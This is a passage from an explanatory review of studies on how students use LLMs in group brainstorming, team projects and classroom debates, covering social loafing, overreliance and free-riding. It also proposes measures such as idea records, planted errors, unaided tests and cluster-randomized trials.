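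People's ratings of their own effort fell from 5.7 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale when they used the model, which may be a sign of loafing, though the drop was not quite significant. Members also seemed to lose track of who was trying. The correlation between people's ratings of their own effort and other members' ratings of it was 0.61 without the model and 0.19 with it.

The comparison has a weakness because every group worked without the model in the first round and with it in the second. Kamada and colleagues swapped the topics but not this order, so people might have written less in the second round because they were tired or bored.

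In the third round, people again worked in threes with the model, and each wrote an average of 4.3 ideas, or about 13 per group. Output had risen by more than half, which makes tiredness a less likely explanation for the earlier drop, since tiredness should have reduced output further. The topics had changed by then and may have been easier, or people may have stopped playing with the chatbot once they were used to it. The rise also suggests that the drop from 17.4 to 8.1 may overstate the model's lasting effect.

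In the fourth round, people worked alone with the model and wrote 6.6 ideas each, compared with 4.3 in groups, a difference that was not quite significant. Kamada and colleagues suggest that being in a group strengthens reliance on AI and makes loafing more likely. But people rated their effort about the same in both rounds, and duplicates could explain some of the gap. If three people working apart each suggest that the library open later, each gets credit for the idea, while in a shared channel only the first person to type it does.

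### Why people write fewer ideas

People who brainstormed with an LLM reported both loafing and doing a different kind of work. Memmert and colleagues report that one participant in the food waste experiment admitted "i became lazy", and another wrote that "instead of thinking hard, I let the AI write ideas". A third described the task as having to "read the ideas put forth and decide which ones make the cut". That participant was still working, but at choosing ideas, much as Farah did with the chatbot's suggestions about the canteen.

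According to Filatova and Victorino, Memmert and Tavanapour had already warned that counting people's own ideas might miss this kind of work. The food waste experiment partly supports the warning. Participants requested suggestions 206 times, which would have produced about 618 ideas, and copied 177 of them. They left out about seven in ten, so they weren't copying everything that appeared.

Participants who used the model also reported about the same cognitive load as those who didn't. If they had mainly been putting in less effort, they should have found the task less demanding. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference, and some participants may have put in less effort while others worked harder at judging suggestions.

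#### Reading time

Time spent reading suggestions could account for much of the drop from five ideas to four. The 37 people with GPT-3.5 each requested about 17 suggestions, which the app limited to 20 words each. Reading up to 340 words at 240 words a minute would take up to nearly a minute and a half. Someone who steadily produces five ideas in ten minutes would lose about 0.7 of an idea in that time, and judging the suggestions would take longer still.

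This estimate is rough. Many suggestions were probably shorter than the limit, and people tend to have most of their ideas in the first few minutes, so losing time later loses them fewer ideas. People who requested more suggestions did write fewer ideas of their own, with a correlation of −0.42. Reading the suggestions may have taken up their time, or they may have pressed the button because they had run out of ideas.

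#### Obvious ideas

An LLM can also lower the number of ideas a person contributes by suggesting the common ones first. If the chatbot suggests composting and smaller portions, a student who would have thought of both can no longer add them as new ideas. The student's own list gets shorter even if the student tries just as hard.

If this were the main cause, the ideas that people still wrote themselves should have been less common, and so more novel on average. Memmert and colleagues found no significant increase in novelty, but participants in their experiment could write down their obvious ideas before pressing the button. The problem should be worse in a shared channel like the one Kamada and colleagues used, where one member's request shows everybody three ideas.

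Another result suggests that the missing ideas may not have been very good. Memmert and colleagues had GPT-4 rate every idea, including those that participants hadn't chosen, and counted how many of each person's own ideas were above average. This count did not differ significantly between people with and without GPT-3.5. Losing a few weak ideas hardly matters to someone who only wants a good list, but a student who is practising may still need to write them, since nobody knows in advance which ideas will be weak.

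#### Responsibility and pay

Nobody who used GPT-3.5 in the food waste experiment claimed full responsibility for their list. The responsibility they claimed closely followed the share of ideas they had written, with a correlation of 0.71. They may therefore have been accurately describing where the ideas came from, rather than showing that they felt less responsible and tried less.

Atzori and colleagues tested whether pay affects how much people rely on AI. Some participants earned more if raters liked their text, and some competed for a larger reward. Others entered a lottery that paid one person in four, regardless of what they wrote. The lottery gave people the least financial reason to make an effort, yet the payment scheme made no significant difference to how often participants used ChatGPT or how closely their text resembled its answers.

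That isn't strong evidence against loafing, because the schemes also made no difference to the length or quality of the texts. The sums may have been too small to change how hard anyone worked. Where pay did depend on the text, it rewarded quality regardless of who wrote it, so participants had no reason to write without ChatGPT. Marks for individual assignments can also reward a good text regardless of who wrote it.

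#### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation predicts something different. If people loaf because they expect help, they should write less as soon as they know that an LLM will help them. If reading the LLM's ideas uses up their writing time, stopping the clock while they read should bring their output back up. If the LLM has already suggested the obvious ideas, those should be the ideas missing from people's own lists.

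Memmert (2024), in a short paper with preliminary results, describes another useful approach, which varies how complete the suggestions are and what participants are told about their source. The same suggestion takes just as long to read whether people are told it came from a person or an AI, so if what they were told changed their output, the cause would have to be how they regard the source.

### What an LLM adds to brainstorming

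The best-supported benefit is a wider range of ideas. In the food waste experiment, the typical list covered five categories with GPT-3.5 and three without it. *Human-AI Collaboration for Brainstorming* also reports a large increase in range, from an experiment with 52 people and the same model. One participant in the food waste experiment said that the AI had "included fields that I didn't think about before". But the increase came from the model's ideas, and people's own ideas were no more wide-ranging than before.

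An LLM may help most when somebody is stuck. Memmert, Mies and Bittner (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model*, split 58 people into two groups by their scores on a creativity test and gave some of them GPT-4 support. The less creative participants came up with more ideas with support, and originality improved in both groups. A student who is silent because nothing comes to mind is not free-riding, and a suggestion or two might be enough to get them started.

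LLMs can also relieve production blocking, since someone typing to a chatbot doesn't have to wait for a turn. Sharing one laptop doesn't help much, because the students still have to take turns talking and must also take turns with the laptop. The wait disappears only if they write separately, as in the AI-augmented brainwriting that Shaer and Cooper (2024) studied. Filatova and Victorino found no significant effect of ChatGPT on blocking, but they asked about hesitation at the start of the session, which is a different problem.

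An LLM could probably also help students who are afraid of being judged, though the evidence so far is thin. That fear leads people to share fewer ideas, and shy students can try an idea out on a chatbot before anybody else hears it. Filatova and Victorino found that students in ChatGPT groups were not significantly more comfortable expressing their ideas, and that anxious students were not significantly more satisfied with ChatGPT sessions than with ordinary ones. Kamada and colleagues found no significant change in how safe people felt in their group. Both experiments were small, and members of both kinds of group still had to share their ideas in front of the others.

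Working in a group still seems to be worthwhile when an LLM is available. Kamada and colleagues compared groups with individuals, both using the model, and raters found the ideas that people wrote in groups more original, more detailed and better at combining different perspectives. Originality, for example, averaged 3.9 out of 7 in groups and 3.2 for individuals. Each person wrote fewer ideas when working in a group. Here too, the group round always came first.

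A chatbot can widen the range of ideas on each group's list without widening the range across the class. Memmert and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Holzner and colleagues, which found that people produce more creative work with generative AI than without it, but that their ideas are less diverse. This can happen if everybody receives similar suggestions. Suppose eight groups each cover three categories of their own, and the chatbot gives every group the same two extra ones. Every list becomes broader, but the class gains at most two categories. If the groups also stop looking for unusual ideas of their own, the class could end up with fewer categories than it would have without the chatbot.

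## How students use LLMs in team projects and classroom debates

Students report using LLMs less in team projects than in individual homework, which suggests that working in a group doesn't simply make them more dependent. But one member can use the LLM and share the output with the team, so lower use by each student doesn't mean that less of the team's work comes from an LLM. Brainstorming experiments provide little evidence about this because they last minutes and give everyone the same job, while team projects last weeks and members divide the work.

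### The same students alone and in teams

*Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) followed 96 students through an advanced undergraduate data analysis course at a US university. The students did three assignments alone and three as milestones of a team project, in the same teams throughout. After each assignment, they answered a short survey about whether they had used an LLM, how many prompts they had written and how they had checked the output.

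| Assignment | Done | Used an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing election results | alone | 82.3% |
| Choosing a project topic and finding data | in teams | 39.6% |
| Grouping census data | alone | 85.4% |
| First analysis for the project | in teams | 75.0% |
| Analysing the tone of Yelp reviews | alone | 84.4% |
| Final analysis, report and presentation | in teams | 78.1% |

Students also wrote fewer prompts in teams than alone, averaging 2.11 per assignment compared with 3.31. Nizamani and colleagues conclude that students use LLMs less deliberately in teams, and that differences between the tasks don't fully explain this.

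The tasks explain much of the total drop in LLM use, though. The first team milestone, which required no code, accounts for about three-quarters of it. That milestone was also due on the same day as a coding homework, which may have taken up students' time. On the two later milestones, which involved code, use was only six to nine percentage points below the homework average. Nizamani and colleagues counted anyone who skipped a survey as a non-user, but a gap remains when those students are excluded, with 79% using LLMs in teams and 87% alone. Students who used an LLM on the two later milestones wrote roughly 3.5 prompts each, compared with 3.8 on homework.

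Under-reporting could produce a gap of that size. Nizamani and colleagues acknowledge that students may have hidden some LLM use in teams, where it might seem less acceptable, and suggest that this bias would make the true differences larger than the reported ones. But if students hid their use in teams, the real drop in LLM use was smaller than the reported one.

### Who failed to check the output

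"Did not verify" made up 7.4% of the answers about homework and 32.6% of the answers about team milestones. Most of these answers came from students who had no LLM output to verify, so the increase does not show that overreliance rose.

On team milestones, 33.7% of answers came from students who hadn't used an LLM, which is almost the same as the share reporting no verification. The two shares were also close on homework, where 12.2% of students said they hadn't verified anything and 12.9% hadn't used an LLM. The 7.4% figure is lower because it is a share of all ticks rather than of students, who could tick several methods. The published percentages imply that students ticked "did not verify" about 90 times on team milestones, and that only 15 of those ticks came from students who had used an LLM.

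Nizamani and colleagues repeated the analysis with LLM users only. The table below gives their results. The last row is the team total minus the first milestone.

| | Times a student used an LLM | Did not verify | Ran tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 242 | 3.7% | 59.5% |
| First team milestone (no code) | 38 | 21.1% | 13.2% |
| Later team milestones (code) | 147 | 4.8% | 22.4% |

On tasks with code, then, LLM users were almost as likely to check the output in some way when working in a team as when working alone. The 21.1% is just eight students, and it isn't clear what they should have verified if an LLM had only suggested a topic.

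The drop in testing, however, is large even on the milestones that involved code. Nizamani and colleagues consider this their most practically significant finding because earlier research directly links running tests to learning. They suggest that each member may assume somebody else will catch the mistakes. That would be free-riding, and if nobody catches the mistakes, the whole team overrelies on the LLM.

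### One member may do it for everyone

A sensible division of labour could produce the same figures. Suppose the four students from the canteen exercise take this course. Farah writes the team's code with an LLM and tests it, Ines uses an LLM to polish the report, and Tom and Jonas prepare the presentation without one. All the code has been tested, yet the survey would record two non-users and only one person running tests.

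On the two milestones with code, about 18% of all respondents had used an LLM and run tests. Nizamani and colleagues don't report team sizes or compare answers within teams, so this could mean that teams of five or six had one tester each, or that careful teams had several testers and careless teams had none.

The same problem affects the figures for individual students. Of 95 students, 18 mostly used an LLM on homework but not in teams, while only three did the opposite. In their teams, those 18 may have done more of the thinking themselves, relied on a teammate who was using an LLM, or done less work altogether. The survey had no question about what they did instead, so its results can't distinguish independent work from free-riding.

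### Code that its author doesn't understand

Dividing the work causes trouble when the member who prompts the LLM can't judge its output. Kharrufa, Alghamdi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Integration in Software Engineering Team Projects*, surveyed 39 second-year computing students at a UK university and interviewed eight of them after a seven-week project. Students were allowed to use AI tools to write code but not the design report. One student, who managed a team's code, said teammates treated generated code "like a black box" and handed it over because it seemed to work, which left the manager to debug it. Another student, whose teammates hadn't mentioned using AI, "spent hours fixing code that was written by AI".

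Here overreliance and free-riding occur together. The student who submits the code accepts it without checking it and leaves that work to a teammate. If the teammate gets the code working, the marker sees no sign of either problem. The teammate also gets hours of debugging practice that the other student misses.

Hidden AI use makes faulty code harder to repair. The student who spent hours repairing the code couldn't make sense of the mistakes, which didn't match the teammates' abilities. A reader can normally ask the author what a line of code was meant to do, but an author who pasted it in may not know.

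Nizamani and colleagues cite a related observation from a two-page 2026 paper by Floris Westerman and Sarah Carruthers. Students in the same team held very different attitudes to LLM use, and the resulting tensions stayed hidden unless the team discussed them. Ines might assume that everyone writes their own code while Tom assumes that pasting code from an LLM is fine, and they may not discover the disagreement until the program breaks.

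Kharrufa and colleagues' interviews also show how an LLM can make a free-rider easier to tolerate. One team was disheartened to learn that a member would do nothing, until the others realised what they could do with AI and decided that "we don't really need them". People in Kerr and Bruun's experiments eased off when their own effort seemed dispensable, whereas this team decided that a teammate's effort was dispensable. An LLM may therefore weaken the sucker effect, because covering for an idle teammate takes less work, but it also removes a reason to get that teammate working.

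Other students contributed more because of AI. One interviewee said it bridged the gap between members who knew React, a tool for building web interfaces, and those who didn't, so the less experienced could still do a large part of the project. Of the students surveyed, 77% agreed that AI helped them finish the programming more efficiently, although they rated its help with writing code at only 3.1 out of 5. The survey doesn't show how common black-box code was, or whether the less experienced members could program any better afterwards.

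### Debating with one shared laptop

Classroom debates make it easy to see how students divide the work. *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?* (Zhang, Sun and An, 2025) reports observations of and interviews with 22 students in a design history course at a Chinese university. The students held three debates over four weeks, on questions such as whether ornament is a crime, with five students on each side and the rest in the audience. Teams had ten minutes to prepare before the opening arguments, and later cross-examined each other for 25 minutes. Each team could use ChatGPT 3.5 throughout, but only on one laptop. Members could search the web and message each other on their own devices.

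One member usually became the "AI user", who typed in the team's questions and read out the answers or posted them in a group chat. Other members searched for examples, or took notes and assembled the arguments for the closing speech. Some took on whatever job came up. Roles stayed fixed in some teams and changed along the way in others.

The AI user often became the centre of the team. One student thought that this person knew the most because they had seen both ChatGPT's answers and everybody's arguments. Some AI users passed on only the parts of ChatGPT's answers they thought relevant or mixed in their own ideas, so their teammates couldn't always tell which ideas were ChatGPT's. The other four debaters on a team could therefore depend on ChatGPT without using it themselves. In a survey like the one Nizamani and colleagues used, all four might have answered that they hadn't used an LLM.

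Several students felt they were thinking less. One said that ChatGPT gave so many answers at once that "our team skips the thinking phase". Another said that summarizing the team's discussion had turned into "reading from AI's script". A third noticed that the team paid more attention to ChatGPT's text than to its opponents, although debaters find openings for a rebuttal by listening. A fourth said that once a team had built its case on ChatGPT's outline, members felt the case was complete and resisted new ideas.

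These comments are clearer evidence of dependence than of overreliance, because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether teams accepted bad arguments. Not everyone simply trusted ChatGPT's answers. One student's team criticised its opinions before using them, which strengthened the team's own views. Another relied on it less after it got facts wrong.

Lack of time, rather than laziness, probably explains some of the lost thinking. ChatGPT's replies averaged 640 words, which would take nearly three minutes to read, and teams had ten minutes to prepare. One student complained that understanding all the ideas left no time for personal thinking. Shorter replies might have left students more time to think.

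Nervous and inexperienced speakers benefited most clearly. Students who didn't know how a debate worked got an outline from ChatGPT of what to say and what the other side might answer. One who was "not very good at speaking in public" learned how to open a speech and set out its points. Another had been afraid of bothering the teacher with questions but felt little anxiety about asking ChatGPT. When a team ran out of ideas, even ChatGPT's absurd suggestions could get people talking again. These are students' own accounts, though, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether students could give better speeches afterwards without ChatGPT.

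The study had no control group, so it can't show how much thinking ChatGPT replaced. With ten minutes to prepare, a team without ChatGPT might have read out a web page. Zhang and colleagues also credit the one-laptop rule with making students divide the work and talk to each other, but they didn't compare these teams with teams that had five laptops.

### Student groups with and without an AI member

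Two newer studies compare groups with and without an AI, and neither found that students simply withdrew. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), students solved problems in groups with a supportive AI teammate, a contrarian one or none. They typically sent 12 messages with the supportive AI, 11 with the contrarian one and 10 without an AI. These differences were not significant, and neither were those in message length or in how evenly members shared the talking.

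Adding an AI to the chat therefore doesn't necessarily make students write less. But we can't tell from message counts who thought of the ideas. And if the students thought the undercover AI was a classmate, they had no particular reason to rely on it as they might on ChatGPT.

The other experiment looked at how groups manage their work, for example by noticing that they are off track or agreeing to change their approach. In *Human-AI Collaboration Reconfigures Group Regulation from Socially Shared to Hybrid Co-Regulation*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 71 university students, nearly all in groups of three, to work with or without an AI. The groups discussed a case of academic misconduct and planned a shopping route. The AI, which used GPT-4o mini, asked members to explain their answers, give examples or let others speak, but didn't offer solutions.

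In groups without the AI, students managed their work purely jointly in 94% of the episodes that the researchers identified. With the AI, they did so in only 8%, but in another 85% they managed the work jointly while one member also guided or reassured another. Students negotiated their strategy together in 83% of episodes with the AI and 82% without it. So groups with the AI were still deciding things together, while also directing and encouraging each other more.

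*Building Regulation Capacity in Human-AI Collaborative Learning* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that groups with and without the AI performed equally well. It adds that the groups without the AI worked in Microsoft Teams while the others used a purpose-built platform, so the software may have caused some of the differences in how they talked.

Neither experiment settles what happens when an LLM can write the group's answer. An AI that asks a student to explain an idea gives that student more work, whereas ChatGPT often gave the debate teams text to read out.

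### Asking an LLM instead of a classmate

An LLM can also replace help from teammates. Kharrufa and colleagues interviewed one student who found it useful to paste a design document into ChatGPT for feedback instead of always asking a teammate to review it. Another used ChatGPT as a mentor in place of teaching staff and said, "I don't have to rely on real-life interactions."

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of replacement in an experiment with 248 US knowledge workers, mostly analysts, researchers or software developers. Participants imagined preparing a presentation due the same day. In some scenarios they had used AI for a task, and in others they had not. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback.

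Participants were on average 0.24 points less willing to get help from a colleague when they had used AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points), followed by getting feedback on a piece of work (0.26). There was no significant drop when they wanted reassurance or needed to look up information. One participant still valued colleagues' help but needed it less, because "I can work with the AI to get what I need".

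Participants were about 0.31 points more willing to seek help when they used the AI in a shared workspace, where colleagues could see the exchange, than when they used it privately. They explained that their colleagues would already know the background and could see that they had tried to solve the problem themselves. Whether the AI had assisted with the task or done it for them made no significant difference to their willingness to seek help.

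These results come from imagined situations, and Chow and colleagues didn't observe anybody asking for help. They also recruited only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and didn't distrust it, so the results may not apply to more sceptical workers. Students differ from both groups because they are supposed to be learning and may share a mark with the person they ask. Chow and colleagues cite early evidence from education that access to generative AI can reduce how often students seek help from classmates or instructors.

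A student who asks an LLM instead of a teammate may be working hard, but the teammate misses a chance to practise explaining, and the student loses a second reader. If Ines had asked Farah about leaving hot dishes out overnight, Farah might have spotted the danger. The benefit for shy students involves the same tradeoff. The debater who asked ChatGPT instead of the teacher avoided an awkward moment, but the teacher didn't find out what the debater hadn't understood.

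## How to measure dependence and free-riding in a group

It takes four measures to tell whether students in a group depend on an LLM, overrely on it or leave the work to each other.

| Measure | Calculation | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Idea record | LLM ideas on the final list ÷ all ideas on the list | Dependence |
| Planted errors | Wrong suggestions accepted ÷ wrong suggestions shown | Overreliance |
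| Effort alone and in the group | 1 − (own output in the group ÷ own output alone) | Social loafing |
| Unaided test | Average score after practice without the LLM − average score after practice with it | Missed learning |

A teacher can first have students do a short task alone, without the LLM. Students then do similar tasks in groups, some with the LLM and some without, while an observer or the software records where each idea came from. About a week later, each student takes the unaided test. The planted errors belong in a separate session, because a student who learns one as fact may do worse on the test for that reason alone.

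### Recording where each idea came from

For every idea, the record should show who or what suggested it first, and whether the group kept it, changed it or rejected it. The half-hour in the canteen would look like this:

| | Own ideas | Chatbot ideas kept | Chatbot ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Farah | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Jonas | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 29 ideas on the list came from the chatbot, so the LLM's share is 31%. For individual students, the share ranges from 6% for Ines to 100% for Farah. Tom's share can't be calculated because he has no ideas on the list, so the record also needs to give the number of ideas per student. The rejected ideas matter too, since they are the only sign that Farah was judging what she read.

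Someone has to keep this record during the session, because people soon forget where ideas came from. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people each came up with 40 short ideas and wrote a sentence about every one, using a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they named the source of an idea correctly 66% of the time. They were right in 92% of cases when both the idea and the sentence were their own, but in only 38% when they had written the sentence about a chatbot's idea. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, so people were mostly claiming the chatbot's ideas as their own. A student who writes up an LLM's idea for the group report may make the same mistake in good faith when a lecturer asks whose idea it was.

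Activity logs are easier to collect but don't show where ideas came from. *AI-Driven Contribution Evaluation and Conflict Resolution* (2025) proposes calculating statistics for each student, such as word counts, messages sent, meetings attended and the longest silence. These would show when a student was absent or silent, but word counts would also rank a student who pastes in 600 words from a chatbot above one who writes 200 words of their own.

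Even a careful idea record can't show when a student is reading out an idea from a phone. It also can't show whether Farah would have thought of her eight ideas herself, given time, or whether a student learned anything from the ideas the group kept.

### Planting errors and counting how many get through

To measure overreliance, a teacher needs to know which suggestions are wrong, and the simplest way is to insert some wrong ones among the LLM's suggestions. The overreliance rate is the number of wrong suggestions students accept divided by the number of wrong suggestions they see.

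Suppose the four students sort 20 leftover dishes into those the canteen may sell the next day and those it must throw away. The lecturer has prepared a chatbot that classifies each dish and gets five wrong. Each student privately writes down a decision on each dish before the group discusses it.

| | Wrong verdicts accepted | Right verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 3 of 5 | 12 of 15 |
| Tom | 5 of 5 | 15 of 15 |
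| Farah | 1 of 5 | 14 of 15 |
| Jonas | 3 of 5 | 9 of 15 |
| All four | 12 of 20 (60%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |

The overreliance rate is 60%, but students would have made some of these mistakes without the chatbot. Suppose 40 other students sort the same dishes unaided and make the same mistakes 25% of the time. At that rate, four students would make about five of these mistakes on their own, and the chatbot accounts for the other seven. The figure to report is the difference between the two rates, 35 percentage points.

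Leaving out the error rate without AI can make overreliance look much worse than it is. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether examples of a tutor's praise were effective. When an AI gave an example the wrong label, the tutors misjudged it 66% of the time and the online recruits 76%. Without any label, they misjudged the same examples 52% and 54% of the time. The wrong labels therefore raised the error rate by 14 percentage points for the tutors and 22 for the recruits.

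How often students accept right verdicts matters too, because somebody who rejected everything would have an overreliance rate of zero but get no help from the chatbot. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, warns that how often people agree with an AI doesn't show whether they were right to. For example, Ines and Farah each agreed with the chatbot 15 times out of 20, but Ines accepted three wrong verdicts and Farah only one. Jonas accepted 60% of the wrong verdicts and 60% of the right ones, so he is sceptical but no better than chance at telling them apart.

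*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) shows that an accuracy score alone can hide overreliance. With an LLM, 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. They adopted the LLM's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, but kept their own correct answer only 65% of the time when it was wrong. When the LLM's advice included a supporting citation, they adopted correct advice more often (77%, compared with 34% without a citation) but resisted wrong advice much less often (35%, compared with 92%).

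To calculate these rates, researchers need the answer each person gave before seeing the advice. Collecting it is now standard, but it may change the behaviour they want to measure, because someone who has just worked out an answer can compare the advice with it. Asking for an answer first is itself a cognitive forcing function. To find out how students normally behave, it is better to take the baseline answers from other students.

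For numerical answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes "weight of advice", which is how far people move from their first answer towards the AI's. If Jonas guesses that the canteen throws away 40 kg of food a day, the chatbot says 80 kg and he settles on 60 kg, he has moved halfway and the weight is 0.5. The weight measures how strongly the advice influenced him, but not whether it should have.

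If the four students give one joint answer per dish, they have five chances to accept an error instead of the 20 they would have if they answered separately, and Farah's objections may stop the others from accepting one. The joint answer shows whether the group accepted an error but not which students would have accepted it on their own. Even private answers are a weak measure of any one student, since a single changed decision moves a student's rate by 20 points. The rates are more useful for comparing many groups.

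Planted errors also have to be believable. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) modelled its errors on mistakes that LLMs make, such as invented facts and outdated information. Chen and colleagues made sure the AI's first five suggestions were right, so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in it early on. Afterwards the lecturer has to tell students which suggestions were wrong, particularly when the subject is food safety.

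### Planting errors when there is no right answer

Brainstorming has no answer key, but a brief can make some ideas wrong. Suppose the canteen brief says no idea may require extra staff. The lecturer can then plant a suggestion that sounds sensible but breaks this rule, such as paying somebody to stand by the trays and encourage smaller portions. If the prepared chatbot shows six such ideas and two end up on the group's list, the overreliance rate is 33%. If the group replaces the person with a poster that encourages smaller portions, it has corrected the suggestion, so that idea doesn't count as accepted.

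The method comes from research on design fixation, in which people stick too closely to solutions they have already seen. *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017) describes a 1991 experiment in which Jansson and Smith showed some student designers examples with deliberate faults, including features that contradicted the brief. One brief, *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, ruled out straws and mouthpieces. Students who saw the examples tended to repeat their main features, even when instructed to avoid particular ones.

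*Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (Howard, Maier and colleagues, 2013) used the same tasks with 12 teams of four students. In the first session, the teams produced 86 designs containing 76 of the faults. After a lecture on fixation, they produced 89 designs with 48 faults.

No team worked without an example, though, so we can't tell how many of these faults the examples caused. Across all three sessions, the coffee cup designs contained 33 faults, and 24 of them were leaks, a mistake students can make without seeing an example. An LLM experiment therefore needs unaided groups that work from the same brief. These groups have no planted ideas to accept, so the experiment has to compare the number of rule-breaking ideas on each list. If groups with the LLM average three and unaided groups average one, the LLM has added about two per list.

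This test only shows whether students check ideas against the brief. It will not detect dull or impractical suggestions that break no rule, or students who leave all the checking to somebody else.

### Comparing effort alone and in the group

Once an LLM is available, measuring social loafing takes four conditions instead of two. Here are invented figures for the number of ideas that Jonas thinks of himself:

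| | Alone | In the group | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the LLM | 12 | 8 | 33% |
| With the LLM | 6 | 5 | 17% |

The student contributes least when he has both the group and the LLM. His contribution drops less in the group when he has the LLM because he already relied on it when he worked alone, so the smaller drop does not show that the LLM halved his loafing. Comparing 12 with 5 would also be misleading, because it mixes the effect of the group with the effect of the LLM.

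The tasks should be equally hard and of the same kind, unlike the homework and team milestones that Nizamani and colleagues compared. Students should do them in different orders. In the group conditions, students should write their ideas separately, or the drop will include ideas they lost while waiting to speak.

Counting ideas undervalues students who spend their time judging suggestions, so it also helps to ask students about their effort. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, asked students to rate their mental effort from 1 to 9 after each of three programming tasks. Students with and without ChatGPT both averaged about 2.9 after the first task. By the third, the average was 5.2 without it and 4.0 with it, although the groups' difficulty ratings did not differ significantly. But such ratings can miss a real decline. In the circuit board experiment,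 students who followed a robot found fewer defects but said they had tried just as hard.

Researchers can't infer a student's motive from a drop in effort. Jonas might have agreed to write up the list while the others came up with ideas.

### Testing students without the LLM

In an unaided test after the canteen session, each student could spend ten minutes alone listing ways to cut paper waste in the library, which takes the same skill.

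*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind. The researchers recruited 1,222 people online and analysed the results of 1,058. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, and about half, chosen at random, could ask GPT-5, which already had the solutions. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem, but wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers counted skipping as giving up.

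| | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved repeat | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is partly an artefact. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with the AI could pass that check by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they checked ability before anyone had the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six. The six-point gap is the better estimate for fractions and was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

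Giving up explains only part of the lower scores. In the repeat, people who had used the AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for the others. Those who mostly asked the AI for answers did worst, solving 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

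Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their results can't show whether the effect lasts. Bergh and Vassar tested students again after 48 hours. They gave first-year computing students three C programming tasks, with either ChatGPT or Google search without its AI features, and analysed results from 55 of them.

| | With ChatGPT | Without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 89% | 69% |
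| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Average time on the tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |

The students with ChatGPT handed in better code but remembered less about it. Straight after the session, 48% of them could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of those without ChatGPT. The gap in memory didn't grow significantly over time, so the students with ChatGPT seem to have taken in less rather than forgotten faster.

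The test measured how well students remembered general concepts and details of their own solutions. It did not measure programming skill, since nobody had to write new code unaided. The students without ChatGPT also spent about eight minutes longer on the tasks, and Bergh and Vassar point out that they can't separate the benefit of that extra time from the benefit of thinking harder.

Both experiments tested people who had worked alone. Their method of testing each person individually also works for groups, because a group result would not show who had learned what. The size of the effect may be different in groups. Members can learn by explaining things to each other, which might reduce the harm, but they can also miss practice by leaving the work to the LLM or to a teammate.

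Tom would probably do badly on the unaided test whether or not his group had a chatbot. Comparing groups with and without a chatbot shows how much the LLM changed learning overall, and the idea record helps to explain individual results. A low score for Farah, whose ideas all came from the chatbot, suggests dependence, while a low score for Tom, who had no ideas, suggests free-riding. A short test beforehand would help show whether either of them was weaker to begin with.

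### What questionnaires can establish

A questionnaire can cover months of coursework, unlike a half-hour session. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities about their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it and how they thought about their coursework. Students who used it more reported less reflection (coefficient −0.66), less need to understand the material (−0.21) and less critical thinking (−0.41). The −0.66 means that a student whose use was one standard deviation above average would typically be 0.66 standard deviations below average in reflection. The −0.21 needs caution because its published confidence interval, 0.09 to 0.34, has the opposite sign.

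In the survey, students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more, so they may be the ones to watch. Neither seniority nor experience with AI significantly changed this pattern.

None of this proves that AI made anyone think less. Students who dislike reflecting may turn to AI more often, or a heavy workload may increase AI use and leave less time for reflection. Either could produce the same coefficients. The researchers chose the direction of the arrows in their statistical model, from AI use to thinking, based on theory. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one time shows association, not causation. To test for causation, researchers have to randomly assign access to the LLM.

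### Counting groups instead of students

In group work, that random decision has to apply to whole groups, because a lecturer can't give the chatbot to only some of the students at a table, and what one member does affects the rest. Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024), in *Including variants on randomized trials*, call this design a cluster-randomized trial. Such trials have less statistical power than trials that randomize the same number of individuals, but they suit treatments that apply to a whole group (Billot, 2024).

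The power falls because members of a group tend to resemble each other. If Farah persuades her group to check everything, four students will score well for one reason. The *design effect* measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

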